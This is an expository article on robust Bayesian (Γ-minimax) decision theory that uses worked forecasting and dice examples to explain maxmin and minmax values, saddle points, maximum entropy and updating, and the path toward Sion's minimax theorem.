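# When the maxmin value equals the minmax value in a game against an adversary who chooses the prior: Sion's theorem, saddle points and uniqueness

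## What is the game between a decision maker and an adversary who picks the prior?

In decision theory, a problem under uncertainty consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of decisions, and a loss for every combination of the two. A weather forecaster, for example, has to announce a number before knowing whether it will rain. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states. A decision maker who accepts a single prior can choose the decision with the smallest average loss under that prior. Often, though, nobody can name a single prior with confidence. The forecaster may be willing to say only that the chance of rain lies between 20% and 70%. One rule is to keep every prior that fits, judge each decision by its largest average loss over those priors, and choose the decision whose largest average loss is smallest.

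The rule amounts to a two-player zero-sum game. The decision maker picks a decision, an imaginary adversary picks a prior from the set, and the decision maker's average loss under that prior is the adversary's gain. It can matter who moves first, and the theory of these games is largely about the conditions under which it doesn't.

### States, decisions and expected loss

The state is s, the decision is a and the loss is L(s, a). The *expected loss* L(P, a) is the average loss of decision a when the state comes from the prior P. The adversary may choose P from a set of distributions Γ, called the *prior set*.

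In the forecasting problem the state is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and p is the probability of 1. The forecast a may be any number from 0 to 1, and the loss is the squared error (s − a)². The forecaster loses (1 − a)² with probability p and a² with probability 1 − p, so

L(p, a) = p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a² = a² − 2pa + p.

The prior set consists of every p from 0.2 to 0.7. For a fixed forecast, expected loss is a straight line in p. *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) shows more generally that, for any loss function with finite losses, the expected loss under a mixture of two priors is the same mixture of the two expected losses.

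A *Bayes decision* minimises expected loss under a given prior, and the *Bayes risk* of that prior is the smallest expected loss attainable under it. The forecaster's expected loss can be rewritten as (a − p)² + p(1 − p), so the Bayes forecast is a = p and the Bayes risk is p(1 − p).

A decision can also be a plan that assigns an action to each possible set of data, in which case the expected loss averages over the data as well. In the game here, the decision maker chooses the plan before seeing the data. Another procedure is to wait for the data, update every prior in the set and choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that the two procedures do not generally recommend the same action.

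### Where the worst-case rule comes from

The statistician Abraham Wald outlined a general theory of statistical decisions in 1939 and recognised its connection with game theory in 1945. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald observed that in many problems one cannot assume that a prior exists, and that even when one exists, the experimenter usually does not know it. Wald thought it reasonable in such cases to minimise the maximum risk. In the corresponding game, "Nature" chooses the true state and the experimenter chooses the procedure. Wald acknowledged that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose, but argued that it may not be unreasonable for an experimenter who does not know Nature's choice to behave as if Nature were hostile. Wald added that the mathematics is useful even to someone who rejects that attitude.

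Wald's adversary may choose any prior, which ignores whatever the decision maker knows. In *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors*, Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic (2022) credit Herbert Robbins with proposing in 1951 to restrict the adversary to a family Γ of plausible priors. The resulting rule is called Γ-minimax or robust Bayes. It reduces to ordinary Bayesian choice if Γ contains one prior, and to Wald's rule if Γ contains every prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) also describes these two special cases.

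The practical argument for using a family of priors is that people can seldom state a prior exactly, which is where Brani Vidakovic's tutorial *Γ-Minimax* starts. But they can often state a constraint on it. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) builds Γ from bounds on prior moments, such as a mean, or on the probability that a quantity falls in a known interval. The forecaster's range from 0.2 to 0.7 is a bound of the second kind. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic work with a richer family when they remove noise from a signal. A limit on the signal's energy confines each coefficient to a bounded interval but doesn't determine how the coefficient is distributed there, so they use a family of distributions on that interval.

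Economists reached the same rule from observed choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begin with Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment of 1961. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single prior fits these preferences, because they imply that black and red in urn B each have a probability below one half, and the two probabilities must add up to one. A set of priors can fit them if people value each bet at its lowest expected payoff. For example, if someone thinks that the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, either bet on urn B is worth $30 to them and either bet on urn A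 is worth $50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler characterized this rule using two distinctive axioms and standard conditions such as transitivity and continuity. *Certainty-independence* means that mixing two options with the same sure thing never reverses the preference between them. *Uncertainty aversion* means that someone indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as well as either. A person's preferences satisfy all these conditions exactly when the person ranks options by their minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. Unless the person is indifferent among all options, the preferences determine that set uniquely.

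None of this shows that Γ-minimax is a wise rule. Grünwald and Dawid use it throughout but stay neutral on its merits, and they warn that it has problems, as every minimax method does. The questions about the order of moves arise whether or not the rule is wise.

### The maxmin value and the minmax value

Suppose first that the adversary must commit to a prior openly. The decision maker sees P and answers with a Bayes decision, so the adversary collects the Bayes risk of P. The most the adversary can secure in this way is the *maxmin value*:

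sup over P in Γ of [ inf over a of L(P, a) ].

Now suppose that the decision maker commits first. The adversary sees a and answers with the most damaging prior in Γ. The smallest loss the decision maker can guarantee is the *minmax value*:

inf over a of [ sup over P in Γ of L(P, a) ].

The supremum, sup, is the least upper bound of a set of numbers. It equals the maximum when there is one, and otherwise the numbers get arbitrarily close to it without reaching it. The infimum, inf, is the greatest lower bound. Game theorists call the maxmin value the lower value and the minmax value the upper value. A prior that attains the maxmin value is a *least favourable prior*, and a decision that attains the minmax value is a *worst-case decision*.

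Throughout, the decision maker minimises loss. In papers that use utilities, the decision maker maximises instead, and since a utility is a loss with its sign reversed, "maxmin" and "minmax" swap. The "maxmin expected utility" of Gilboa and Schmeidler is therefore the negative of the *minmax* value here, and they say that minimax loss and maxmin utility are equivalent. Minimax *regret* is a separate criterion, which compares each loss with the smallest loss attainable in the same state.

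The maxmin value never exceeds the minmax value. For any prior P₀ in Γ and any decision a₀,

inf over a of L(P₀, a) ≤ L(P₀, a₀) ≤ sup over P in Γ of L(P, a₀).

The left-hand side does not involve a₀ and the right-hand side does not involve P₀, so the supremum of the left over all P₀ is at most the infimum of the right over all a₀. The proof needs no assumption about Γ, the decisions or the loss. It formalises the fact that a player does at least as well moving second, after seeing the other's move, as moving first.

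The two values need not be equal. Wald explained why equality matters in terms of spying. If the values are equal and each player has a strategy that attains the common value, neither can gain by finding out what the other will do. If the values differ, at least one player can always gain from that knowledge. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the values are equal when both players have finitely many strategies and may randomise. With infinitely many strategies they can differ, and Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 gives the best-known general conditions under which they are equal.

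### Solving the forecasting game

If the adversary commits to p first, the forecaster answers a = p and loses p(1 − p). The maxmin value is the largest such loss for p between 0.2 and 0.7, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5.

Suppose the forecaster commits first. The expected loss is a² + p(1 − 2a). For a forecast below 0.5, the coefficient of p is positive, so the adversary picks p = 0.7 and the loss is (a − 0.7)² + 0.21, which falls as a rises towards 0.5. For a forecast above 0.5, the adversary picks p = 0.2 and the loss is (a − 0.2)² + 0.16, which grows as a moves away from 0.5. The best forecast is therefore a = 0.5, with a worst-case loss of 0.25, so the minmax value is also 0.25.

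| Forecast a | Loss at p = 0.2 | Loss at p = 0.5 | Loss at p = 0.7 | Worst case over Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.45 | 0.2225 | 0.2525 | 0.2725 | 0.2725 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The worst-case forecast is 0.5, not the midpoint of the range, 0.45. It is an *equaliser*, a decision with the same expected loss under every prior in Γ, so the adversary's choice of prior does not change the expected loss. Knowing that p lies between 0.2 and 0.7 does not help the forecaster, because that range includes the most damaging prior, 0.5. An adversary free to use any p between 0 and 1 would do no better. A range from 0.2 to 0.4 would have helped, because the worst-case forecast would then be 0.4, which guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.24.

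Grünwald and Dawid study the two-state problem with every prior allowed, using the Brier score. For two states, that score is exactly twice the squared error used here, so their game has the same optimal prior and forecast, and its value is 0.5.

### Saddle points

A *saddle point* is a pair (P*, a*), with P* in Γ and L(P*, a*) finite, such that

L(P, a*) ≤ L(P*, a*) ≤ L(P*, a) for every P in Γ and every decision a.

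The left inequality means that the adversary cannot gain by changing the prior alone, and the right inequality means that the decision maker cannot gain by changing the decision alone. In the forecasting game, the pair is p = 0.5 and a = 0.5. Changing p alone leaves the loss at 0.25, and changing a alone raises it to 0.25 + (a − 0.5)².

A saddle point exists exactly when the maxmin and minmax values are equal and finite and both players can attain them. Suppose first that (P*, a*) is a saddle point. By the left inequality, the worst-case loss of a* is L(P*, a*), so the minmax value is at most L(P*, a*). By the right inequality, the Bayes risk of P* is also L(P*, a*), so the maxmin value is at least L(P*, a*). Since the maxmin value never exceeds the minmax value, both equal L(P*, a*), and P* attains the maxmin value while a* attains the minmax value.

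For the converse, suppose that both values equal a finite number V, that P* attains the maxmin value and that a* attains the minmax value. Then

V = inf over a of L(P*, a) ≤ L(P*, a*) ≤ sup over P in Γ of L(P, a*) = V.

Every term equals V, which gives the two saddle-point inequalities. Attainment has to be assumed separately because, as Grünwald and Dawid note, a game can have a value even when the least favourable prior, the worst-case decision, or both do not exist.

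### Why the decision maker may randomise and the adversary need not

If the forecaster must instead say "rain" or "no rain" and loses 1 for a wrong answer, there are only two decisions, with nothing between them. A *randomised decision* provides the intermediate options. The forecaster says "rain" with some probability q, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and "no rain" otherwise. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, a straight line in q. Randomising works for any set of decisions, because a mixture of two randomised decisions is also a randomised decision, and its expected loss is the corresponding average of their expected losses.

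*Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that the minimax theorem for finitely many states fails without randomised procedures. Randomising can lower the minmax value because it gives the decision maker more decisions to choose from. It leaves the maxmin value unchanged, because under a known prior an average of expected losses is never below the smallest of them, so every Bayes risk stays the same. With squared error, randomising does not lower the minmax value either. A forecaster who tosses a fair coin between 0.3 and 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.29 whatever p is, which is worse than the 0.25 from announcing 0.5.

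The adversary could randomise too, by drawing the prior at random. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to choose between p = 0.2 and p = 0.7. Expected loss is linear in p, so each forecast has the same expected loss as it would under p = 0.45, which is already in the prior set Γ. Grünwald and Dawid use this argument to ignore random choices by the adversary whenever Γ is convex, because Γ then contains the average of the priors. If Γ held only the two endpoints, the coin toss would give the adversary an option that Γ doesn't contain.

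### Convexity, compactness and semicontinuity

Theorems that guarantee a saddle point usually combine conditions on the shape of the two sets with conditions on the loss. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025), for instance, proves that a saddle point exists given compactness, a convex set of decisions, and an expected loss that is upper semicontinuous and linear in the prior and lower semicontinuous and convex in the decision. The forecasting game satisfies all these conditions, and small changes to it show what purpose some of them serve.

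A set is *convex* if it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. The interval of priors from 0.2 to 0.7 is convex, and so is the interval of forecasts from 0 to 1. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points. At p = 0.5, for example, the forecasts 0.2 and 0.8 both have an expected loss of 0.34, while the forecast halfway between them has 0.25. A function is *concave* if its graph never falls below that line, so a straight line is both convex and concave. The forecaster's expected loss is *convex-concave*, meaning it is convex in the forecast, which the forecaster chooses to minimise the loss, and concave in p, which the adversary chooses to maximise it. The Bayes risk p(1 − p) is also concave, because it is the minimum of a family of straight lines, one for each forecast.

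A set of numbers is *compact* if it is closed and bounded, which means that it includes its endpoints and does not extend to infinity. Suppose the forecaster rules out 0.5, so that the prior set holds every p from 0.2 up to but not including 0.5. The adversary can choose p = 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499, which give Bayes risks of 0.24, 0.2499 and 0.249999. The maxmin value is still 0.25, and so is the minmax value, which the forecast 0.5 still attains. But no prior in the set reaches 0.25, because the priors that get closer and closer to it converge to 0.5, which is outside the set. The game therefore has a value but no saddle point.

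*Semicontinuity* prevents a similar failure inside the set. A *lower semicontinuous* function never jumps up in the limit. Squared error is continuous, but suppose we add a penalty of 0.1 for announcing exactly 0.5. The worst-case loss is then 0.2541 at a = 0.49 and about 0.2504 at a = 0.499, and it jumps to 0.35 at a = 0.5. The minmax value remains 0.25, but no forecast attains it. The penalty also destroys convexity. Reducing the loss at 0.5 instead would not cause the same failure, because a downward jump does not prevent the minimum from being attained.

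The adversary needs the opposite condition, that expected loss is *upper semicontinuous* in the prior, meaning it never jumps down in the limit. If a sequence of priors with increasing expected loss converges, the limit prior then gives at least as high an expected loss as any prior in the sequence. This condition always holds with two states, because expected loss is a straight line in p, but it can fail with infinitely many.

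## What does a saddle point give the decision maker?

In the forecasting game, the worst-case forecast of 0.5 is also the Bayes forecast under the least favourable prior. By Theorem 4.1 of Grünwald and Dawid, the same is true in every game with a saddle point, so the decision maker can look for the prior first and then work out the decision from it.

### The theorem and its proof

Write H(P) for the Bayes risk of a prior P. Let (P*, a*) be a saddle point and let V stand for its expected loss, L(P*, a*). Then:

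1. a* is a Bayes decision under P*, and H(P*) = V.
2. P* has the largest Bayes risk in Γ, so it is a least favourable prior.
3. a* is a worst-case decision, and V is the value of the game.

The first claim restates the right-hand saddle-point inequality, L(P*, a*) ≤ L(P*, a) for every decision a. The other two follow from the earlier argument that the maxmin and minmax values are equal at a saddle point. In terms of the Bayes risk, every prior P in Γ satisfies

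H(P) ≤ L(P, a*) ≤ V = H(P*).

No prior has a larger Bayes risk than P*, and a* loses at most V under every prior. Every decision loses at least V under P*, so no decision can guarantee a smaller loss.

The theorem makes a worst-case decision easier to find. The direct method is to find the most damaging prior for each decision and then compare the results. If a saddle point exists (later sections give conditions), the decision maker can instead maximise one concave function, the Bayes risk, and then compute a Bayes decision under the maximising prior.

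The second step can leave a choice, because a prior may have several Bayes decisions and some of them may be bad in the worst case. For example, the forecaster must say "rain" or "no rain", loses 1 for a wrong answer, and says "rain" with probability q. The Bayes risk is largest when the probability of rain, p, is 0.5. Every q then gives an expected loss of 0.5, so every q is a Bayes decision. But if p may lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, the expected loss can reach 0.8 for always saying "rain" and 0.7 for always saying "no rain". Only q = 0.5 guarantees an expected loss of no more than 0.5. Grünwald and Dawid use the version of this example with every prior allowed, and remark that the least favourable prior is then no help at all in finding the decision that is best in the worst case.

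### Bayes risk as a measure of uncertainty

If even the best decision under a prior has a high expected loss, the prior leaves a lot of uncertainty about what matters for the decision. Grünwald and Dawid therefore call the Bayes risk the *generalised entropy* of the prior, and each loss function defines its own generalised entropy.

The best-known case comes from *logarithmic loss*. The forecaster announces a probability q(x) for every outcome x and loses −log q(x) when x occurs, so a low probability on the actual outcome is expensive. If the outcomes really have probabilities p(x), the best announcement is p itself. Announcing q instead adds an average loss of

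Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. The Bayes risk is then −Σ p(x) log p(x), which is Shannon's entropy from information theory.

The table gives the Bayes risk of a two-state prior under three losses, with natural logarithms.

| Chance of rain | Squared error | Logarithmic loss | Wrong answer costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.3 |
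| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.325 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three are concave, which means that losing information never lowers the Bayes risk. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the chance of rain is 0.5 or 0.9. Under squared error, a forecaster who sees the coin has an expected loss of 0.25 or 0.09, which averages 0.17. A forecaster who doesn't see it faces a 0.7 chance of rain and has an expected loss of 0.21.

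In these terms, the adversary at a saddle point picks the prior that leaves the decision maker most uncertain. Under logarithmic loss, this is the distribution in Γ with the largest Shannon entropy. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had recommended the same distribution, on other grounds, to anyone who must choose one from a set. His *maximum entropy principle* has long been controversial. Grünwald and Dawid credit Flemming Topsøe with interpreting it in terms of games in 1979, and they extend that interpretation to other losses.

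### A die with a mean of 4.5

Jaynes illustrated the principle with a die in lectures at Brandeis in 1962. *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) quotes the problem. A die has averaged 4.5 spots over a very large number of tosses, whereas an honest die would average 3.5. The task is to find the probability that each face should have on the next toss.

Jaynes took the average as a constraint on the probabilities. The prior set Γ then contains every distribution on the six faces with mean 4.5. One such distribution gives 4 and 5 probability 0.5 each, and another gives 1 probability 0.3 and 6 probability 0.7.

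Consider a forecast of the exponential form

q(n) = exp(c + bn), for n = 1, …, 6.

The forecast's logarithmic loss on face n is −c − bn, which is linear in n, so the expected loss depends only on the mean of n. Every prior in Γ has mean 4.5, so the expected loss is always −c − 4.5b. The forecast is therefore an equaliser, and the adversary cannot gain by choosing a different prior in Γ.

The decision maker must not be able to gain either. This requires q to be a Bayes forecast under some prior in Γ, and under logarithmic loss the only prior that makes q a Bayes forecast is q itself. So q must be a probability distribution with mean 4.5. These two requirements fix b and c, making each face about 1.449 times as likely as the one before it. The pair (q, q) is then a saddle point, and by the theorem q is both the maximum entropy distribution in Γ and the worst-case forecast.

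The table shows this forecast beside the worst-case forecast for the same die under the *Brier score*. This score adds up the squared differences between the announced probabilities and the outcome, counting the face that came up as 1 and the others as 0.

| Face | Forecast for logarithmic loss | Logarithmic loss on this face | Forecast for Brier score | Brier score on this face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
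| 1 | 0.054 | 2.912 | 0.024 | 1.176 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 2.541 | 0.081 | 1.062 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 2.170 | 0.138 | 0.948 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 1.799 | 0.195 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 1.428 | 0.252 | 0.719 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 1.057 | 0.310 | 0.605 |

The logarithmic forecast is an equaliser. For the die that shows only 4 and 5, the expected loss is (1.799 + 1.428)/2, or about 1.614. For the die that shows only 1 and 6, it is 0.3 × 2.912 + 0.7 × 1.057, which is also about 1.614.

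An equaliser does not always have the best guarantee. A forecast of one sixth for every face is also an equaliser, since it loses log 6, about 1.792, whichever face comes up. Its guarantee is worse than that of the saddle-point forecast because it is not a Bayes forecast under any prior with mean 4.5.

The Brier forecast comes from a formula in *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021), where "logical entropy" is the Bayes risk under the Brier score. Here the probabilities themselves rise linearly from face to face, so the score falls linearly. The constraint is the same as before, but the least favourable prior has changed with the loss. It would be odd to read either distribution as describing the die, because how someone scores a forecast has no effect on how the die lands.

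Van Enk sides with critics of Jaynes's solution who see no particular reason to turn an observed average into a constraint on the probabilities of the next toss. A Bayesian could instead start from a flat distribution over the die's unknown chances and update on the average. Van Enk finds that, in the limit of infinitely many tosses, this gives probabilities of 0.062, 0.078, 0.103, 0.153, 0.262 and 0.342 for faces one to six. The standard deviations are large, for example 0.196 for a six. Even an average of exactly 3.5 doesn't give the uniform distribution. Faces three and four get 0.193 each, and faces one and six get 0.141 each.

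The saddle point supports a narrower claim about guarantees and does not refute any of this. Against a die that shows 4 three quarters of the time and 6 the rest, which also has mean 4.5, the Bayesian forecast loses about 1.676 on average, compared with 1.614 for the maximum entropy forecast. Someone who believes in the flat distribution should accept the risk of this larger loss, but the maximum entropy forecast is the right choice for someone who knows only the mean and wants the best guarantee under logarithmic loss.

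### A saddle point need not be an equaliser

Many worst-case decisions are not equalisers, although all the ones so far have been. Suppose the forecaster with squared-error loss knows that the chance of rain p lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The Bayes risk p(1 − p) decreases as p rises over this range, so the least favourable prior is the endpoint p = 0.6. The Bayes forecast at that prior is 0.6, and its expected loss is 0.24.

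We can check that this is a saddle point by fixing the forecast at 0.6 and letting p vary. The expected loss is then 0.36 − 0.2p, which falls from 0.24 at p = 0.6 to 0.18 at p = 0.9, so the adversary does worse by moving away from 0.6. The forecaster cannot gain by moving either, because 0.6 is the Bayes forecast under p = 0.6.

The forecast 0.5 is an equaliser in this game because it loses 0.25 whatever p is. Insisting on it would increase the forecaster's loss by at least 0.01 under every prior in the set.

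The die is another example of this if its mean is 5 and the loss is the Brier score. No forecast can be both an equaliser and a Bayes forecast under a prior in Γ, because its six probabilities would have to lie on a straight line, which would make the probability of a 1 negative. *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* gives the solution as 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. This forecast's score falls in a straight line from 1.3 for a 2 to 0.5 for a 6, but the score for a 1 is also 1.3, not the 1.5 that the line would give. Any die with mean 5 that never shows a 1 therefore gives an expected score of 0.7, the full value, while a die that shows 1 with probability 0.2 and 6 with probability 0.8 gives only 0.66.

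Grünwald and Dawid work out a case with three outcomes, −1, 0 and 1, and a known mean. The worst-case Brier forecast is an equaliser when the mean lies between −2/3 and 2/3. Outside that range, it is an equaliser only in the trivial cases where the mean is −1 or 1 and Γ contains a single distribution.

They also prove that when Γ contains every distribution on the states, the least favourable prior puts all its weight on the states where the worst-case decision does worst. Suppose the state may be 0, 0.5 or 1 and the loss is squared error. The worst-case decision is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 if the state is 0 or 1 and no loss if the state is 0.5. The least favourable prior divides its weight equally between 0 and 1. Any prior that puts weight on 0.5 gives this decision a lower expected loss, so the decision is not an equaliser.

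### When data arrive

Nothing so far has involved learning. Grünwald and Dawid warn that maximum entropy is incompatible with Bayesian updating and that their generalisation has the same problem. A small example shows what goes wrong for worst-case decisions.

Let Y be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 otherwise. The forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 0.3. Before forecasting, they will see X, the reading of an instrument that shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. They know nothing about how the reading relates to the rain. The loss is squared error.

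A prior is now a joint distribution of X and Y. The chance of rain is u after a reading of 0 and v after a reading of 1. The two must average 0.3, so v = 0.6 − u, and u can be anything from 0 to 0.6. The prior set contains one prior for each such u.

Suppose the forecaster chooses a plan in advance, with one forecast for each reading. If u = v = 0.3, the reading carries no information, so the Bayes plan is to forecast 0.3 either way, with an expected loss of 0.21. This plan is an equaliser, meaning that its expected loss is the same under every prior in the set, because the expected loss of a constant forecast depends only on the overall chance of rain, which is always 0.3. The prior with u = v = 0.3 and the constant forecast 0.3 therefore form a saddle point with value 0.21.

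Now suppose the forecaster waits, sees a reading of 0 and solves the problem again. Given the reading, the chance of rain could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. This range includes 0.5, so the new worst-case forecast is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. A reading of 1 leads to the same range and forecast, so the forecaster can predict before seeing the reading that they will abandon the plan.

The switch leaves the forecaster worse off by the forecaster's own standard. Under every prior in the set, always forecasting 0.5 loses 0.25 and always forecasting 0.3 loses 0.21. The table shows why switching looks better at the time, using the prior with u = 0.6 and v = 0.

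| Forecast | Loss after a reading of 0 | Loss after a reading of 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After a reading of 0, the forecaster worries that u is 0.6 and that the plan will lose 0.33. After a reading of 1, they would have worried that v is 0.6. But u and v average 0.3, so they cannot both be 0.6. The forecaster takes this into account when planning in advance but ignores it when solving the problem again after the reading.

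The widening of the range, from exactly 0.3 to anything between 0 and 0.6, is an instance of *dilation*. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007) repeats a more extreme example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The chance of heads on the second toss is one half before the first toss, but could be anything from 0 to 1 after it.

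Dilation can be reasonable as a description of what someone knows, but combined with worst-case choice it produces *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best plan in advance differs from the best decision after the observation. In Grünwald and Halpern's example, the forecaster must predict whether Y is 0 or 1, a wrong prediction incurs a loss of 1, and Y is 1 with probability two thirds. The best plan in advance is to predict 1 regardless of the data, with an expected loss of one third. After any observation, a forecaster who follows the worst-case rule tosses a fair coin instead, with an expected loss of one half.

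### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern argue that the two answers are consistent because they solve different games against an adversary they call a bookie. In the first game, the bookie picks a joint distribution from the set, and then both players see X. The worst-case plan chosen in advance is optimal in this game, both before and after X appears. In the second game, the bookie sees X before picking the distribution, and solving the problem afresh after seeing X is optimal, both before and after X appears. Each game has a saddle point when there are finitely many observations, outcomes and actions. In the second game, the observation helps both players but may help the bookie more, so seeing it can leave the decision maker worse off.

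This explains the numbers in the rain example. A bookie who picks late can set u = 0.5 after a reading of 0 and v = 0.5 after a reading of 1, and collect 0.25 every time. Together, those choices imply an overall chance of rain of 0.5, although the forecaster knows it is 0.3.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* generalises the point. When every prior in the set gives the data the same distribution, solving afresh is equivalent to choosing a plan in advance against a larger set, in which Nature picks a fresh member after each observation. The larger set can contain beliefs that the decision maker has ruled out. In the paper's example, an official believes that the effect of a policy, which may be positive or negative, averages zero. Approving the policy regardless of the data has an expected loss of zero. If the official instead takes the worst case after each possible result of a study and averages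 these worst cases, the loss is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the study points in the right direction. This loss rises from zero for a useless study (p = 0.5) to 1 for a perfect one. The paper concludes that solving afresh is defensible only when the enlarged set implies no new beliefs about the quantity of interest.

The two procedures agree when the set contains every combination that a bookie who moves late could construct. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) uses a condition of this kind, which Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider call *rectangularity*. If the forecaster knows that u lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and that v lies between 0.5 and 0.7, with no link between them, then planning in advance and solving afresh both give a forecast of 0.4 after a reading of 0 and 0.5 after a reading of 1. In the original problem, the condition fails because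 the overall chance of 0.3 ties u to v.

Few decision makers face an actual bookie, as the 2007 paper acknowledges. In practice, they need to decide which set of priors describes what they know. In the rain example, the known chance of 0.3 is a reason to prefer the plan made in advance.

A worst-case plan can be less cautious than its name suggests. Grünwald and Halpern mention the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is equally likely to be behind each of three doors and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses when both of the other doors hide goats. Always switching loses only when the car is behind the door first picked, which has probability one third however the host chooses, so switching is an equaliser. It is also the Bayes plan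 if the host chooses at random between two goats, so switching and this random choice form a saddle point. The worst-case plan is therefore the textbook answer, and it needs no assumption about how the host chooses.

### Updating the least favourable prior

The forecaster can look at the data and still keep to the plan by updating only the least favourable prior, rather than every prior in the set. In the rain example, X and Y are independent under that prior, so the chance of rain, and therefore the forecast, is still 0.3 after either reading.

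This works for every saddle point in which the decision is a plan. By Theorem 4.1 the plan is Bayes under the single prior P*, so it prescribes a Bayes action after each observation, except perhaps those with probability zero under P*. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* proves this for Wald's rule and for minimax regret, and notes that it extends to sets of priors. Grünwald and Halpern had similarly observed in 2007 that the worst-case plan amounts to conditioning a single special prior, which depends on the loss function.

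Updating P* produces beliefs under which the planned action is optimal, but those need not be the decision maker's beliefs. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* therefore cautions against treating the updated P* as a justification for sticking to the plan. P* depends on the particular decision problem, as it did for the die, whereas a Bayesian uses the same prior for every problem. The paper instead proposes using the updated P* as a test, in which the plan loses its credibility if the implications of the updated P* are absurd in light of the data.

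The paper applies the test to a medical choice under minimax regret. The least favourable prior plays the same role under regret as under loss, because the two differ only by a term that the decision maker cannot affect. Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the standard treatment and 99 of 100 recover on a new one. The recovery rates are 55% and 99%, a gap of 44 percentage points with a standard error of about 2. For this trial design, the minimax-regret rule subtracts half the number of patients in each group from the number who recover and selects the treatment with the larger result. The result is 50 for the standard treatment and 49 for the new one, so the rule selects the standard treatment.

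Every least favourable prior in this problem assigns probability 1 to the true recovery rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points, and no data can change that. To defend that recommendation by updating such a prior, one would have to be certain of a difference of that size. Hardly anyone who had seen the results would be, and most doctors would prescribe the new treatment.

The rain example passes the same test more easily, because it is ordinary for a forecaster to believe that an unfamiliar instrument is uninformative, even without evidence for it.

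The paper's remedy is to change the criterion for choosing a plan in advance, so that the best plan is also optimal after each observation. The decision maker first chooses a set of beliefs to use after each possible observation, then finds each plan's worst case within each set, and picks the plan whose worst cases have the lowest average. In the rain example, with the range from 0 to 0.6 after each reading, this criterion selects the forecast 0.5. The forecaster is then consistent over time, but loses 0.25 instead of the 0.21 that the abandoned plan would have lost.

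## What does Sion's theorem say, and why is it true?

A game has a saddle point only if its maxmin and minmax values are equal. Between 1928 and 1958, mathematicians found increasingly general conditions that guarantee equality, ending with Sion's theorem. The original proof of Sion's theorem used specialised tools, but a later proof uses little more than the fact that an interval cannot be split into two disjoint, nonempty closed sets.

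### From von Neumann to Sion

John von Neumann presented his minimax theorem in Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in 1928. It covers games in which each player has finitely many strategies and randomises by choosing a probability for each one. A player's possible probabilities form a *simplex*, which is a line segment for two strategies and a triangle for three. The expected payoff is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each player's probabilities when the other player's stay fixed. Von Neumann proved that the maxmin and minmax values of such a game are equal. Mathematicians now connect the theorem with fixed points and linear inequalities. Kjeldsen (2001) argues in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* that the 1928 proof mentions neither and that von Neumann recognised the connections only gradually.

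Many problems in statistics need larger games, such as one in which a forecaster may announce any number from 0 to 1 and so has infinitely many decisions. In 1952 Hellmuth Kneser proved equality for payoffs that are linear in each variable when both players choose from convex sets and only one of the sets is compact. In December of that year, Fan's report *Minimax Theorems* dropped the requirement that the sets be convex. It requires instead that for any two decisions and any weights, there is a decision whose loss under every prior is at most the weighted average of their losses. In the forecasting game, for example, the forecast 0.5 loses less than the forecasts 0.3 and 0.7 do on average, whatever p is. The priors must satisfy the same condition with the inequality reversed.

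Other mathematicians instead relaxed convexity to quasi-convexity. The *sublevel set* of a function at level c contains every point where the function is at most c, and a function is *quasi-convex* if all its sublevel sets are convex. Every convex function is quasi-convex, but the converse fails. The function √|a| is not convex, because it flattens out on both sides of 0, but it is quasi-convex, because its sublevel set at a positive level c is the interval from −c² to c². A function is *quasi-concave* if, for every c, the points where it is at least c form a convex set.

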